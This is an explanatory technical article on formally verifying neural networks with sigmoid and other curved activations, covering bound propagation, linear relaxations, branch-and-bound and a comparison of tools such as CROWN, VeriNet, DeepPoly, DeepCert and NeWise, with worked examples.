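# Verifying neural networks with sigmoid and other non-ReLU activations: adjustable bounds, branching and the loss of precision

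## What a verifier computes and why ReLU is the easy case

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves as specified on every input in a given region. It analyzes the region as a whole, because even a tiny region of images contains infinitely many inputs, which can't all be tested one at a time. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or, quite often, no answer before the time limit.

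VNN-COMP is the field's annual contest, in which the organisers run every tool on the same kind of hardware with standard file formats. The sixth round, in 2025, had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The seventh took place in Lisbon in 2026 and aimed to compare the tools' scalability and speed objectively (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

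Researchers developed the strongest verification methods around the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). ReLU is an activation function, the nonlinear step that a neuron applies to the weighted sum it receives. Its graph consists of two straight pieces, whereas sigmoid, tanh, GELU and sine have none. Methods for these curved functions reuse most of the ReLU techniques, so this section first explains how those techniques work and which part depends on the pieces being straight.

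### The verification problem

Let C be the region of inputs, and let h(x) be a single number, computed from the network's outputs on input x, that is positive exactly when the specification holds. The task is to prove

h(x) > 0 for every x in C.

Image robustness is the standard example. A classifier gives each class a score, and x₀ is an image it classifies correctly. The function h(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The set C is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, which contains every image whose pixels each differ from those in x₀ by at most ε. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 grey values between 0 and 1, so with ε = 0.1 each value can change independently by up to 0.1. A proof that h is positive throughout C shows that no combination of these changes alters the label.

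Other specifications have the same form. Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes an aircraft collision-avoidance network that scores each manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score. One desired property is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1500 when a slow intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and the aircraft itself is fast. Here h is 1500 minus that score, and C is a set of distances, speeds and angles.

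A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Completeness is harder because it requires determining the sign of the exact minimum of h over C. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method always solves it in polynomial time.

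Most verifiers therefore start by computing a lower bound on the minimum of h, which is easier than computing the minimum itself. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may violate the property or the bound may be too loose. An input that violates the property in the simplified version of the network but not in the real one is a *spurious counterexample*.

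### Bound propagation

A verifier usually gets a lower bound by replacing every activation function with straight lines and carrying the result back to the input in a single backward pass. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) describes this method for general activations and calls it CROWN.

Begin at the output. There h is an exact weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations,

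h = w₁σ(z₁) + … + wₙσ(zₙ) + d,

where σ is the activation function and each z is the number that enters a neuron. Suppose that every z has proven limits l ≤ z ≤ u, its *pre-activation interval*, and that over this interval two lines enclose the activation:

az + b ≤ σ(z) ≤ a′z + b′.

Such a pair of lines is called a *linear relaxation*. To get a lower bound on h, the verifier replaces each curve with a line that cannot increase its term. This is the lower line if the term's weight is positive and the upper line if it is negative, because subtracting something larger makes the total smaller. The right-hand side is then a linear function of the z's.

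Each z is in turn an exact weighted sum of the activations one layer down. Substituting those sums gives a new coefficient for every neuron in that layer, and the same sign rule applies to the new coefficients. The pass continues in this way until it reaches the input, where it leaves

h(x) ≥ A·x + c for every x in C,

with one coefficient in A per pixel. The worst image in the ball is now easy to find. Move each pixel by ε against the sign of its coefficient, which costs ε times the coefficient's absolute value. Adding up the losses gives the final bound, in the form that Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, use:

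A·x₀ − ε‖A‖₁ + c,

where ‖A‖₁, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

The verifier also needs the limits l and u. It finds them by the same procedure, treating each hidden neuron as the output and running a backward pass from there. It must work layer by layer, starting from the first, because the lines in each layer depend on that layer's limits. For m layers of n neurons, the amount of computation grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Wide limits in an early layer force loose lines there, which widen the limits in every later layer.

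### The ReLU relaxation

For a ReLU neuron, the limits l and u leave three cases. If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs z. If u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. Both cases are linear and need no relaxation. The bend falls inside the interval only when l < 0 < u, and researchers then call the neuron *unstable*.

The upper line for an unstable neuron is the chord between the two ends of the graph, u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line is αz, where α may be any number from 0 to 1. It is valid because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Every α in this range gives a sound bound, but the bounds can differ greatly.

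A network small enough to work by hand makes the point. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1 (so x₀ is the origin and ε = 1), and two hidden neurons with z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁. Its output is

h = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 0.6.

The true minimum of h is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −1, so the property h > 0 is true. Now run the backward pass. The first neuron has limits −3 and 3 and a positive weight, so its lower line αz₁ goes in. The second has limits −1 and 1 and a negative weight, so its chord (z₂ + 1)/2 goes in. Collecting terms,

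h ≥ (2α − 0.5)x₁ + αx₂ + 0.1,

and over the square the right-hand side is never less than 0.1 − |2α − 0.5| − α. With α = 1 this bound is −2.4. With α = 0 it is −0.4, and the best choice, α = 1/4, gives −0.15.

Zhang and colleagues chose α for each neuron separately, taking the lower line that leaves the smaller area under the ReLU graph. This gives α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, had always made the lower line parallel to the chord. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the new rule enlarged the certified radius by 26 per cent. But a smaller area does not always give a tighter final bound. The first neuron in the example has symmetric limits, so every α leaves the same area between the two lines, and the rule's tie-break of α = 1 is the worst value available. The best value is 1/4 because of how the neuron's contribution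 combines with its neighbour's, which a rule that looks at one neuron at a time cannot take into account. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, therefore treated the α's as free variables and tuned them by gradient steps for the property being verified.

Even the best α fails to prove this true property, because it gives a negative bound, −0.15. The relaxed network violates the property at x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1, but the real value of h there is 0.6, so this point is a spurious counterexample. Better lines cannot remove it, because with these limits even the tightest convex relaxation of each neuron gives −0.15.

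### Why one split is enough

The tightest convex region around an unstable ReLU is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its area is |l|u/2, which is 2 for a neuron with input range [−2, 2]. A linear-programming solver can use the whole triangle, but bound propagation can use only one lower line at a time.

Cutting the interval at zero gives two separate problems. The function is the constant 0 on [−2, 0] and z on [0, 2], so in each half the upper and lower lines coincide with it, and the area between them falls from 2 to 0. Only a cut at zero does this. A cut at 1, for instance, makes the piece from 1 to 2 exact but leaves the bend inside [−2, 1], with a triangle of area 1 around it. The right place to cut a ReLU is therefore always zero, whatever l and u are, and the only choice left is which neuron to cut.

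In the example, splitting the second neuron settles the matter. Where z₂ ≥ 0, ReLU(z₂) equals x₁ exactly, and the bound becomes

h ≥ (2α − 1)x₁ + αx₂ + 0.6,

which with α = 1/2 is never below 0.1. Where z₂ < 0, the second neuron contributes nothing, and α = 0 gives 0.6. Both cases are positive, so the property holds everywhere, and the smaller of the two bounds is the true minimum. The first neuron never needed a split. Notice also that the best α changed from 1/4 to 1/2 in one case and to 0 in the other, which is why verifiers tune the lines afresh in every case.

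This procedure is called *branch-and-bound*. The verifier bounds the problem, splits it if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats this on each part until it has proved every part or found a real counterexample. A network with n unstable ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of positive and negative sides, and the whole network is a linear function in each one. The search is therefore finite, though it may take too long to be practical.

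This argument has a gap that earlier work mostly overlooked. After a split, plain bound propagation treats the neuron as linear but does not enforce the condition that made it linear. It still computes the worst case over the entire ball, including points on the wrong side of the split. It can even continue working on a combination of splits that no input satisfies. Xu and colleagues proved that branch-and-bound with plain bound propagation is therefore incomplete, even after it has split every neuron, but that it becomes complete if a linear-programming solver detects the impossible combinations among the fully split cases.

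*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes the condition into account with less computation. In the case z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz from the lower bound, with β ≥ 0. This never raises the bound at points that satisfy the condition, so the bound stays valid. At points that violate the condition, the same term raises the bound, which can stop those points from giving the lowest value. The method tunes β alongside α, and any non-negative β is sound.

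Fast bounds and exact splits together work very well on ReLU networks. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with an older branch-and-bound method that solved a linear program for each case. With a one-hour limit, the older method timed out on 54 per cent of the properties and theirs on 1.6 per cent. Some of that gain comes from running many cases in parallel on a graphics processor, but this would help little if the splits did not remove the error. Wang and colleagues' refinement became the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2021 and, as Shi and colleagues report, again in 2023 and 2024.

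### The curved activations

Four curved functions recur in the verification literature. In the table, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

| Activation | Formula | Range | Inflection points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Tanh | (1 − e^(−2z)) / (1 + e^(−2z)) | between −1 and 1 | 0 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | from about −0.17 upwards | −√2 and √2 |
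| Sine | sin z | from −1 to 1 | every multiple of π |

An *inflection point* is a point where the second derivative is zero and changes sign, so the curve switches between bending upwards and bending downwards. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) defines an *S-shaped* function as a bounded, twice differentiable function whose derivative is never negative and which has exactly one inflection point. Sigmoid, tanh and arctan qualify, and all three are convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. GELU does not qualify because it grows without limit, dips below zero for negative inputs before flattening out, and has two inflection points. Sine does not qualify either, since it has infinitely many inflection points and falls as often as it rises.

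Activations other than ReLU are still in use. Sigmoid and tanh control the gates of LSTMs, a family of recurrent networks for sequences. GELU is common in transformers, including the language models BERT and GPT-2. Sine appears in networks that represent images and three-dimensional scenes as continuous functions. Wu and colleagues encountered sigmoids while trying to prove that a classifier withstands fog or a change of brightness. No simple formula describes these changes, so they trained a generative network to produce the altered images and placed it in front of the classifier. Most image generators end in a sigmoid or tanh layer, so the verifier has to handle a curved activation even if the classifier uses only ReLUs.

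The backward pass still works when the activation is curved. It needs one valid line below the function and one above, and such lines exist for a sigmoid, though fitting them takes more care than for ReLU. But a sigmoid is not straight on any interval of positive width, so wherever the verifier splits, both pieces stay curved and some area remains between the lines. Splitting still tightens the bounds, but no finite number of splits makes the network linear. The argument that the search must end with an exact answer therefore no longer applies, and zero is no longer a special place to split.

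### Sigmoid networks came first

Researchers verified sigmoid networks first, and ReLU networks came to dominate the subject much later. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella verified a network with sigmoid neurons in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, and to their knowledge nobody had formally verified a machine-learned function of this kind before. Albarghouthi credits them with the first encoding of a neural network as constraints for verification, and *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) also treats their work as the starting point of the field.

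Pulina and Tacchella's network had only three hidden neurons. It took the six joint angles of an industrial robot arm, the PUMA 500, and predicted one coordinate of the arm's end position. All the training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and they wanted to know whether a prediction could ever fall outside that range. They covered the sigmoid curve with boxes of width p. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the curve rises by at most p/4 across each box, which determines how tall the boxes must be. A constraint solver then searched the boxed network for a violation. If it found one that did not occur in the real network, the program divided p by 1.1 and tried again.

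The solver proved that predictions stay within ±0.575 metres, a range 64 per cent wider than intended. Most of the excess came from the network itself, since the program found real inputs that pushed the output beyond ±0.55. Proving the easier range of ±0.65 took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with boxes a tenth as wide, and about 27 hours with boxes a hundredth as wide. These times were for only three neurons, and the finer boxes were unnecessary because the coarsest had already proved the range.

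ReLU avoids this trade-off. Albarghouthi shows that linear arithmetic with case distinctions can encode a ReLU exactly, so a solver that works on the encoding can find real counterexamples as well as proofs. Enclosing a sigmoid in boxes preserves soundness but gives up completeness. Even with an exact encoding, verification could be slow. Reluplex, the ReLU solver that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. But the exact encoding gave researchers a well-defined problem, and over the following years they developed fast bounds and exact splits to solve it. CROWN brought sigmoid and tanh back into bound propagation in 2018. Branch-and-bound remained mostly limited to ReLU for longer, and as late as 2024 Shi and colleagues wrote that the existing extensions covered only specific and fairly simple kinds of curve.

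## Enclosing a sigmoid between two fixed lines

For an unstable ReLU, the two bounding lines follow a fixed template, with the chord above and a line through the origin below. A sigmoid has no such template because the valid lines depend on where the input interval lies relative to the inflection point at zero. A verifier therefore has to compute a new pair of lines for every neuron, and again whenever that neuron's input limits change.

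The slope of the sigmoid is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). It peaks at 1/4 when z = 0 and shrinks towards zero on both sides. Tanh and arctan have the same shape, so the rules for the sigmoid also apply to them.

### Chords and tangents

A convex curve lies below its chords and above its tangents, and a concave curve does the opposite. These facts settle every interval that stays on one side of zero, and Zhang and colleagues built CROWN's rules for S-shaped functions on them. Write

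k = (σ(u) − σ(l)) / (u − l)

for the slope of the chord, the line that joins the two ends of the curve. If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex over the whole interval. The upper line is then the chord, σ(l) + k(z − l), and the lower line is the tangent at some point d between l and u, σ(d) + σ′(d)(z − d). If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave, so the chord goes below and the tangent above.

Where the sigmoid is convex over the whole input interval, the chord joining the curve's endpoints is the tightest upper line at every point. Any valid upper line must be on or above the curve at both ends, so it is also on or above the chord everywhere in between. The lower line can be the tangent at any point in the interval, but no tangent is tightest everywhere because tangents at different points cross.

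An interval that straddles zero takes more work. A method for finding the upper line also gives the lower one, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). A 180° rotation about the point (0, 1/2) therefore maps the curve onto itself and turns the upper line for [−u, −l] into the lower line for [l, u].

The chord can still serve as the upper line if most of the interval lies on the convex side. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, the thesis that introduced the verifier VeriNet, Henriksen (2019) proved that the chord is valid exactly when its slope k is at most σ′(u), the curve's slope at the right end. A steeper chord would run below the curve just before they meet there. On [−4, 0.5], the chord's slope is 0.134 and the curve's slope at 0.5 is 0.235, so the chord is valid.

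When this test fails, the upper line has to be a tangent that touches the curve at some d ≥ 0. A tangent that touches too close to zero is steep, and it drops below the curve before it reaches l. The tangent at d is valid exactly when its height at l is at least that of the curve:

σ(d) − σ′(d)(d − l) ≥ σ(l).

The left-hand side grows with d, so there is a smallest valid d, and the tangent there passes through the left endpoint of the curve. No formula gives this d directly, but binary search finds it quickly.

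### The interval from −2 to 2

Between l = −2 and u = 2, the sigmoid rises from σ(−2) = 0.119 to σ(2) = 0.881. The chord joining these endpoints has slope 0.190, while the curve has slope 0.105 at both ends, so the chord is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the sigmoid over this interval.

The search for the upper tangent starts with d between 0 and 2. At d = 1 the tangent's height at −2 is 0.141, which is above 0.119, so this tangent is valid and the smallest valid d is at most 1. At d = 0.5 the height is 0.035, which is too low. The next three midpoints, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, give heights of 0.080, 0.109 and 0.125. The search closes in on d = 0.917, where the slope is 0.204. The two lines are

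upper: 0.2041z + 0.5273

lower: 0.2041z + 0.4727.

The lower line touches the curve at −0.917 and passes through its right endpoint. The lines are parallel and 0.0546 apart vertically, so over a width of 4 they enclose an area of 0.218.

The search must stop on the side where the tangent stays above the curve. A tangent at 0.9375 is slightly loose but sound, whereas one at 0.875 runs below the curve near −2, and a verifier using it could certify a false property. Henriksen avoided this problem with a different iteration. It starts at u, takes the slope of the chord from the left endpoint to the current point, and moves to the positive point where the curve has that slope. For sigmoid and tanh, a short formula gives each step, and the tangent at every point reached is a valid bound. From 2 the iteration moves to 1.068 and then to 0.920. VeriNet stops after at most two steps, which here leaves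 the line 0.001 too high at the left end.

### Five rules for choosing the lines

Verifiers with fixed lines differ in which tangent they pick and in how they treat straddling intervals.

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which needs no search. Its upper line passes through the right endpoint of the curve and its lower line through the left one. If the interval straddles zero, both lines have the smaller of the two end slopes, min(σ′(l), σ′(u)). The lines are loose in the middle, but the relaxed neuron's output stays within the true range from σ(l) to σ(u).

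On intervals that straddle zero, CROWN uses the tangent through the opposite endpoint, or the chord if the point of contact would lie beyond the interval. On one-sided intervals it can use any tangent, and usually uses the one at the midpoint.

VeriNet chooses each line to minimise the area between it and the curve. The area under a line equals the interval's width times the line's height at the midpoint m. Every valid upper line has a height of at least σ(m) at m. The tangent at m has exactly that height, so it encloses the least area whenever it is valid. Henriksen proved that the chord is optimal when it is valid, and that the tangent through the endpoint is optimal when neither the chord nor the midpoint tangent is valid.

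This order of preference matters on lopsided intervals. On [−0.5, 4], CROWN's upper line touches the curve at about x = 0.25 and rises to 1.49 at the right end, although a sigmoid never exceeds 1. VeriNet uses the tangent at the midpoint, which is valid here and rises only to 1.14. This reduces the area between the upper line and the curve from 0.65 to 0.29.

Wu and Zhang (2021) presented the tool DeepCert in *Tightening Robustness Verification of Convolutional Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Linear Approximation*. When the chord is a valid bound on one side of the curve, DeepCert uses a tangent parallel to the chord as the bound on the other side. For the sigmoid, the upper tangent touches the curve at the point d where σ(d) = (1 + √(1 − 4k))/2 and k is the chord's slope. This minimises the largest vertical gap between the lines. On [1, 3] that gap is 0.039 with the parallel tangent and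 0.045 with the midpoint tangent, while the areas between the lines agree to three decimals. Henriksen had already suspected that parallel lines might suit VeriNet better, because its propagation measures a neuron's error by the largest distance between its lines.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, returned to the endpoints with a tool called NeWise. (Their group is not the one that developed CROWN.) NeWise requires the upper line to meet the curve at u and the lower line to meet it at l, and minimises the area subject to that. The result depends on how the chord's slope compares with the end slopes:

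- If σ′(l) < k < σ′(u), the upper line is the chord and the lower line is the tangent at l.
- If σ′(u) < k < σ′(l), the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the chord.
- If k exceeds both end slopes, the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the tangent at l.

NeWise and DeepPoly give the same lines when the input interval lies on one side of zero or is symmetric about zero. On other intervals, NeWise's lines are at least as close to the curve as DeepPoly's.

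| Rule | Upper line if l ≥ 0 | Upper line if l < 0 < u | Area on [−2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | tangent at u | through the right endpoint, with the smaller end slope | 1.366 |
| CROWN | any tangent, usually at the midpoint | tangent through the left endpoint, or the chord | 0.218 |
| VeriNet | tangent at the midpoint | chord if valid, then midpoint tangent if valid, then tangent through the left endpoint | 0.218 |
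| DeepCert | tangent parallel to the chord | chord if valid above, parallel tangent if the chord is valid below, otherwise tangent through the left endpoint | 0.218 |
| NeWise | tangent at u | chord if valid, otherwise tangent at u | 1.366 |

### Tighter lines and looser bounds

Judged by area, NeWise's lines on [−2, 2] are more than six times worse than VeriNet's. Yet Zhang, Wu and colleagues give a network on which they prove a property that the least-area lines can't. It has two inputs between −1 and 1, and its output comes down to

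h = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Both neurons have the interval [−2, 2]. The function h increases with each input, so its true minimum is at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where z₁ = −2, z₂ = 0 and h = 0.334. The relaxed network has its minimum at the same corner, whichever of the two kinds of line it uses. The lower bound on h is therefore

7 × (height of the first neuron's lower line at −2) − (height of the second neuron's upper line at 0).

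Nothing else about the lines matters. The least-area lines have heights 0.065 and 0.527, which gives −0.075 and proves nothing. The endpoint tangents have heights 0.119 and 0.671, which gives 0.164 and proves h > 0. Best of all is a mixture, with the endpoint tangent for the first neuron and the least-area line for the second, which gives 0.307. None of the five rules produces this mixture, because each treats two neurons with the same interval alike. (Zhang, Wu and colleagues print −0.079 and 0.177 for the first two bounds, having cut the coefficients to three decimals. The second figure is higher than the exact lines justify.)

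The ranking of the rules also varies on real networks. The same group compared VeriNet, DeepCert and RobustVerifier on 20 sigmoid networks, with 100 random images for each. They measured the certified radius, the largest ε for which a tool can prove that the label doesn't change. VeriNet had the larger average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert on 7, but the difference between them was always under 3 per cent. Wu and Zhang had reported gains of up to 286 per cent for DeepCert over the tools available to them, so most of that advantage must have come from comparison with weaker tools.

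*Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) used a stricter test than area to compare lines. Under this test, a lower line is tighter than another only if it is higher at every point strictly inside the interval. The two candidate lower lines on [−2, 2] can't be ranked this way because they cross at about −1.45. The endpoint tangent is higher to the left of that point and lower to the right.

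Lyu and colleagues found that lines that are tighter in this strict sense sometimes gave looser final bounds. This can happen because a verifier computes each neuron's limits in one backward pass and the output bound in another, and the two passes may use different lines in the earlier layers. Suppose the first pass established that z lies between −2 and 2, but the lines in the second pass let the relaxed value of z fall to −3, which no real input produces. Two valid lower lines for the neuron are the horizontal line at 0.119 and the tangent at −2. The tangent is higher everywhere inside the interval, but at −3 its height is only 0.014, so it gives a worse bound there than the horizontal line, which is still at 0.119.

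Lyu and colleagues' *self-consistency condition* rules this out by requiring every backward pass to use the same pair of lines for the same neuron. The relaxed z then can't leave its limits, because the same lines produced those limits. Their Theorem 1 states that, under this condition and with one line on each side, CROWN's bound equals the exact optimum of the linear program built from the same lines, so a linear-programming solver would add running time without improving the bound. This leads to Theorem 2, which states that if two runs are both self-consistent and one uses lines that are tighter or equal at every neuron, all its bounds are at least as good. The reason is that tighter lines shrink the set of points over which the linear program minimises, and the minimum over a smaller set can't be lower.

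CROWN's original rules satisfy the condition, so a verifier of that kind gains nothing by keeping a line when another valid line is tighter everywhere. But the theorem doesn't rank lines that cross, as the rival tangents do. Lyu and colleagues responded by choosing the points of contact separately for each pass and tuning them by gradient steps. *A Tale of Two Approximations*, by Xue, Liu and colleagues, still places the lines by a rule, but because the proven interval is often too wide, the rule also uses an inner estimate of the range that z actually covers.

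### What "provably tightest" covers

Zhang, Wu and colleagues wanted a definition of tightness that refers to the output. They call a set of lines *network-wise tightest* if, for every score the network produces, no other choice of lines gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound. Finding such lines is in general a non-convex optimisation problem. They solve it in two special cases. For networks with one hidden layer they use a gradient search. For deeper networks they prove that NeWise's fixed rule is network-wise tightest under two conditions:

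1. In the first layer, the weights attached to any one input all have the same sign.
2. In every later layer, no weight is negative.

Under these conditions, raising one input moves every neuron in the network in the same direction. They all reach their minimum at the same corner of the input region, where each z equals its lower limit l. NeWise's lower lines meet the curve at l, so the relaxation adds no error there and the bound is exact.

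The theorem is correct, but it isn't specific to NeWise's lines. The same proof works for any lower line that meets the curve at l and any upper line that meets it at u, as long as neither slope is negative. DeepPoly's lines meet these conditions, and so do horizontal lines at σ(l) and σ(u), which amount to interval arithmetic. On such a network, evaluating it twice, once at each extreme corner, gives the exact range of every score without any relaxation.

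The guarantee also applies to each score separately, whereas robustness depends on the difference between scores. For example, a network with a single neuron whose input z lies in [−2, 2] might have two scores, σ(z) + 0.1 and σ(z), so that the first is always larger by 0.1. The tightest separate ranges are 0.219 to 0.981 and 0.119 to 0.881, which overlap and so don't show which score is larger. Subtracting the scores before bounding them cancels the neuron's output and gives exactly 0.1. Zhang and colleagues recommended this subtraction for CROWN in 2018. However, the subtraction generally produces weights of both signs in the last layer, and the theorem then no longer applies.

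NeWise had the largest average certified radius on all 89 non-negative networks that its developers tested (27 with sigmoid, 30 with tanh and 32 with arctan). The gains were only about 1 per cent on some convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. The largest gain was 208 per cent, over RobustVerifier, on a tanh network for MNIST whose average radius rose from 0.0010 to 0.0032. On the same network, the gain over VeriNet was 146 per cent.

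The abstract gives a larger figure, "up to 251.28% improvement to certified lower robustness bounds". That number comes from the column for the standard deviation of the radius across images, while the average radius on that network rose by 171 per cent. Zhang, Wu and colleagues regard a larger standard deviation as a sign that a method is more sensitive to the individual image, but a wider spread of radii doesn't mean that the certified regions are larger. The non-negative networks were also rather weak classifiers, with test accuracy of about 90 per cent on MNIST and 40 per cent on CIFAR-10.

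On ordinary networks, which have weights of both signs, the results depended on architecture. NeWise had the largest average radius on all 11 convolutional networks, beating DeepCert by 0.6 to 36 per cent. On the nine fully connected networks it did worse than both DeepCert and VeriNet, by 5 to 12 per cent. Its developers suggest that convolutional networks are closer to monotone because they reuse the same weights across the image, but they didn't test this. They concede that for fully connected networks with mixed weights, the best rule can only be found by trial.

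### Looser and richer enclosures

Two lines per neuron are a compromise between precision and cost, and some methods choose differently. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, describe *sector constraints*, which confine the curve to a double wedge. For a sigmoid with output y, one sector is

(y − 0.5)(0.25z + 0.5 − y) ≥ 0.

This places y between the horizontal line at 0.5 and the line of slope 1/4 through the same point. It holds for every z, so it needs no limits on z, but on [−2, 2] it encloses an area of 1, more than four times that of the best pair of lines. Two well-placed sectors fit the curve much better but double the number of inequalities. Newton and Papachristodoulou pass these constraints to a polynomial optimiser, which can use products of variables that a linear method has to discard. They left out slope constraints,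 a related family that links pairs of neurons using the fact that a sigmoid's slope always lies between 0 and 1/4, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons.

A linear program can also use several lines on each side of the curve. Lyu and colleagues used up to three, and their program took about 22 minutes per image on a sigmoid network with five layers of 100 neurons.

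All these enclosures except the slope constraints treat each neuron separately, which loses further precision. In the example h = 7σ(z₁) − σ(z₂), the best separate lines gave a lower bound of 0.307, while the true minimum is 0.334. More lines per neuron wouldn't close the gap. The minimum is at the corner where both inputs are −1, so z₁ is −2 and z₂ is 0. At z₂ = 0, the tightest convex region around a single sigmoid on [−2, 2] still extends up to 0.527, although the curve is at 0.5. But z₂ can range from −2 to 2 only when z₁ is 0, and its range shrinks to the single value 0 when z₁ is −2. A convex region around both neurons together takes this into account and gives 0.334.

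PRIMA, which Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues published in 2022, makes this idea practical for larger networks. It forms small overlapping groups of neurons, typically three at a time, and encloses the pre-activations that each group can jointly take in a polytope, a region with flat faces. It then splits the polytope into parts, bounds the activations on each part, and computes an approximate convex hull of the resulting pieces. An exact hull quickly becomes impractical to compute as the groups grow, and the approximation is still sound because it contains the exact hull. Its faces give linear inequalities that involve several neurons' outputs, and a linear-programming solver uses these alongside the single-neuron constraints. k-ReLU, an earlier method for joint constraints, covered only ReLU, whereas PRIMA also handles sigmoid and tanh.

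## Adjustable bounding lines and how they are optimised

No fixed rule gives the best lines for every network, because the best choice also depends on the other neurons and on the property. A verifier can instead describe the candidate lines by an adjustable number and search for the value that gives the best bound on h. Families of valid lines indexed in this way are called *parametric bounds*. The lower ReLU line αz is the simplest example.

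### The point of contact as a parameter

A bounding line has a slope and an intercept, and many combinations of the two are invalid. In *Fastened CROWN*, Lyu and colleagues introduced FROWN, a method that reduces the choice to one number. By their Theorem 3, if two runs use the same slopes throughout, and one has lower bounding lines that are higher and upper bounding lines that are lower, that run's bounds are at least as good. The theorem doesn't need the self-consistency condition, so it holds even when every backward pass uses its own lines. For any given slope, the verifier should therefore move the line towards the curve until they touch. If the line is tangent to the curve at a point d, its slope is σ′(d) and its intercept is σ(d) − σ′(d)d, so d determines the whole line.

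The table gives FROWN's permitted points of contact. As before, k is the slope of the chord. The tangent through the left endpoint of the curve touches it at a positive point p, and the tangent through the right endpoint touches it at a negative point q.

| Interval | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | chord | tangent at any d from l to u |
| l < 0 < u | chord if k ≤ σ′(u), otherwise tangent at any d from p to u | chord if k ≤ σ′(l), otherwise tangent at any d from l to q |
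| l ≥ 0 | tangent at any d from l to u | chord |

Where the table says "chord", that line is tightest at every point and there is nothing to tune.

Every setting in these ranges is sound. On a one-sided interval, this follows from the curvature. On an interval that straddles zero, the upper tangent is never below the curve to the right of zero, because the curve is concave there. To the left, the curve is convex, so a line that is no lower than the curve at both ends is no lower anywhere between them. The tangent meets this condition because it is above the curve at zero and, since d is at least p, no lower than the curve at l. The same argument holds for the lower line by symmetry.

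The answer is therefore valid even if the search for good values fails. If the verifier stops after a bad step, or before the first one, the bounds may be less precise but are still correct.

### Tuning one line by hand

Suppose that x lies between −2 and 2 and the task is to bound σ(x) − 0.15x from above. The upper tangent may touch the curve anywhere from p = 0.917 to 2. After replacing σ(x) with the tangent at d, the expression is linear in x, so its largest value is at one end of the interval:

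σ(d) − σ′(d)d + 2|σ′(d) − 0.15|.

| Point of contact d | Slope of the tangent | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.917 | 0.204 | 0.635 |
| 1.390 | 0.160 | 0.598 |
| 1.491 | 0.150 | 0.593 |
| 1.683 | 0.132 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.761 |

The first row is the least-area line, which CROWN and VeriNet would use, and the last is the line that DeepPoly and NeWise would use. The best choice lies between them. At d = 1.491 the tangent has slope 0.15, which cancels the −0.15x and leaves the constant 0.593. This is the true maximum of σ(x) − 0.15x, so the bound is exact, although the area between this line and the curve is 0.370, compared with 0.109 for the least-area line.

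A gradient search finds this point by trial. At d = 0.917 the bound falls at a rate of 0.095 per unit of d, so a step size of 5 moves d up by 0.474, to 1.390. The next step overshoots to 1.683 and makes the bound worse. The bound is much steeper on that side, so the third step would move d back to about 0.01, where the tangent cuts through the curve. The verifier prevents this with *projected gradient descent*, which returns any d that leaves its range to the nearest permitted value, here 0.917. With a step size of 5 the search would then cycle through the same values, whereas smaller steps settle close to 1.491.

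### Tuning a whole network

In a network, the same calculation runs through every layer. The backward pass consists of additions, multiplications and a sign check that picks the upper or lower line, so ordinary deep-learning software can differentiate the final bound with respect to all the points of contact at once. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) compares the pass with gradient backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks. Backpropagation also works backwards through the network, but it carries derivatives instead of linear bounds.

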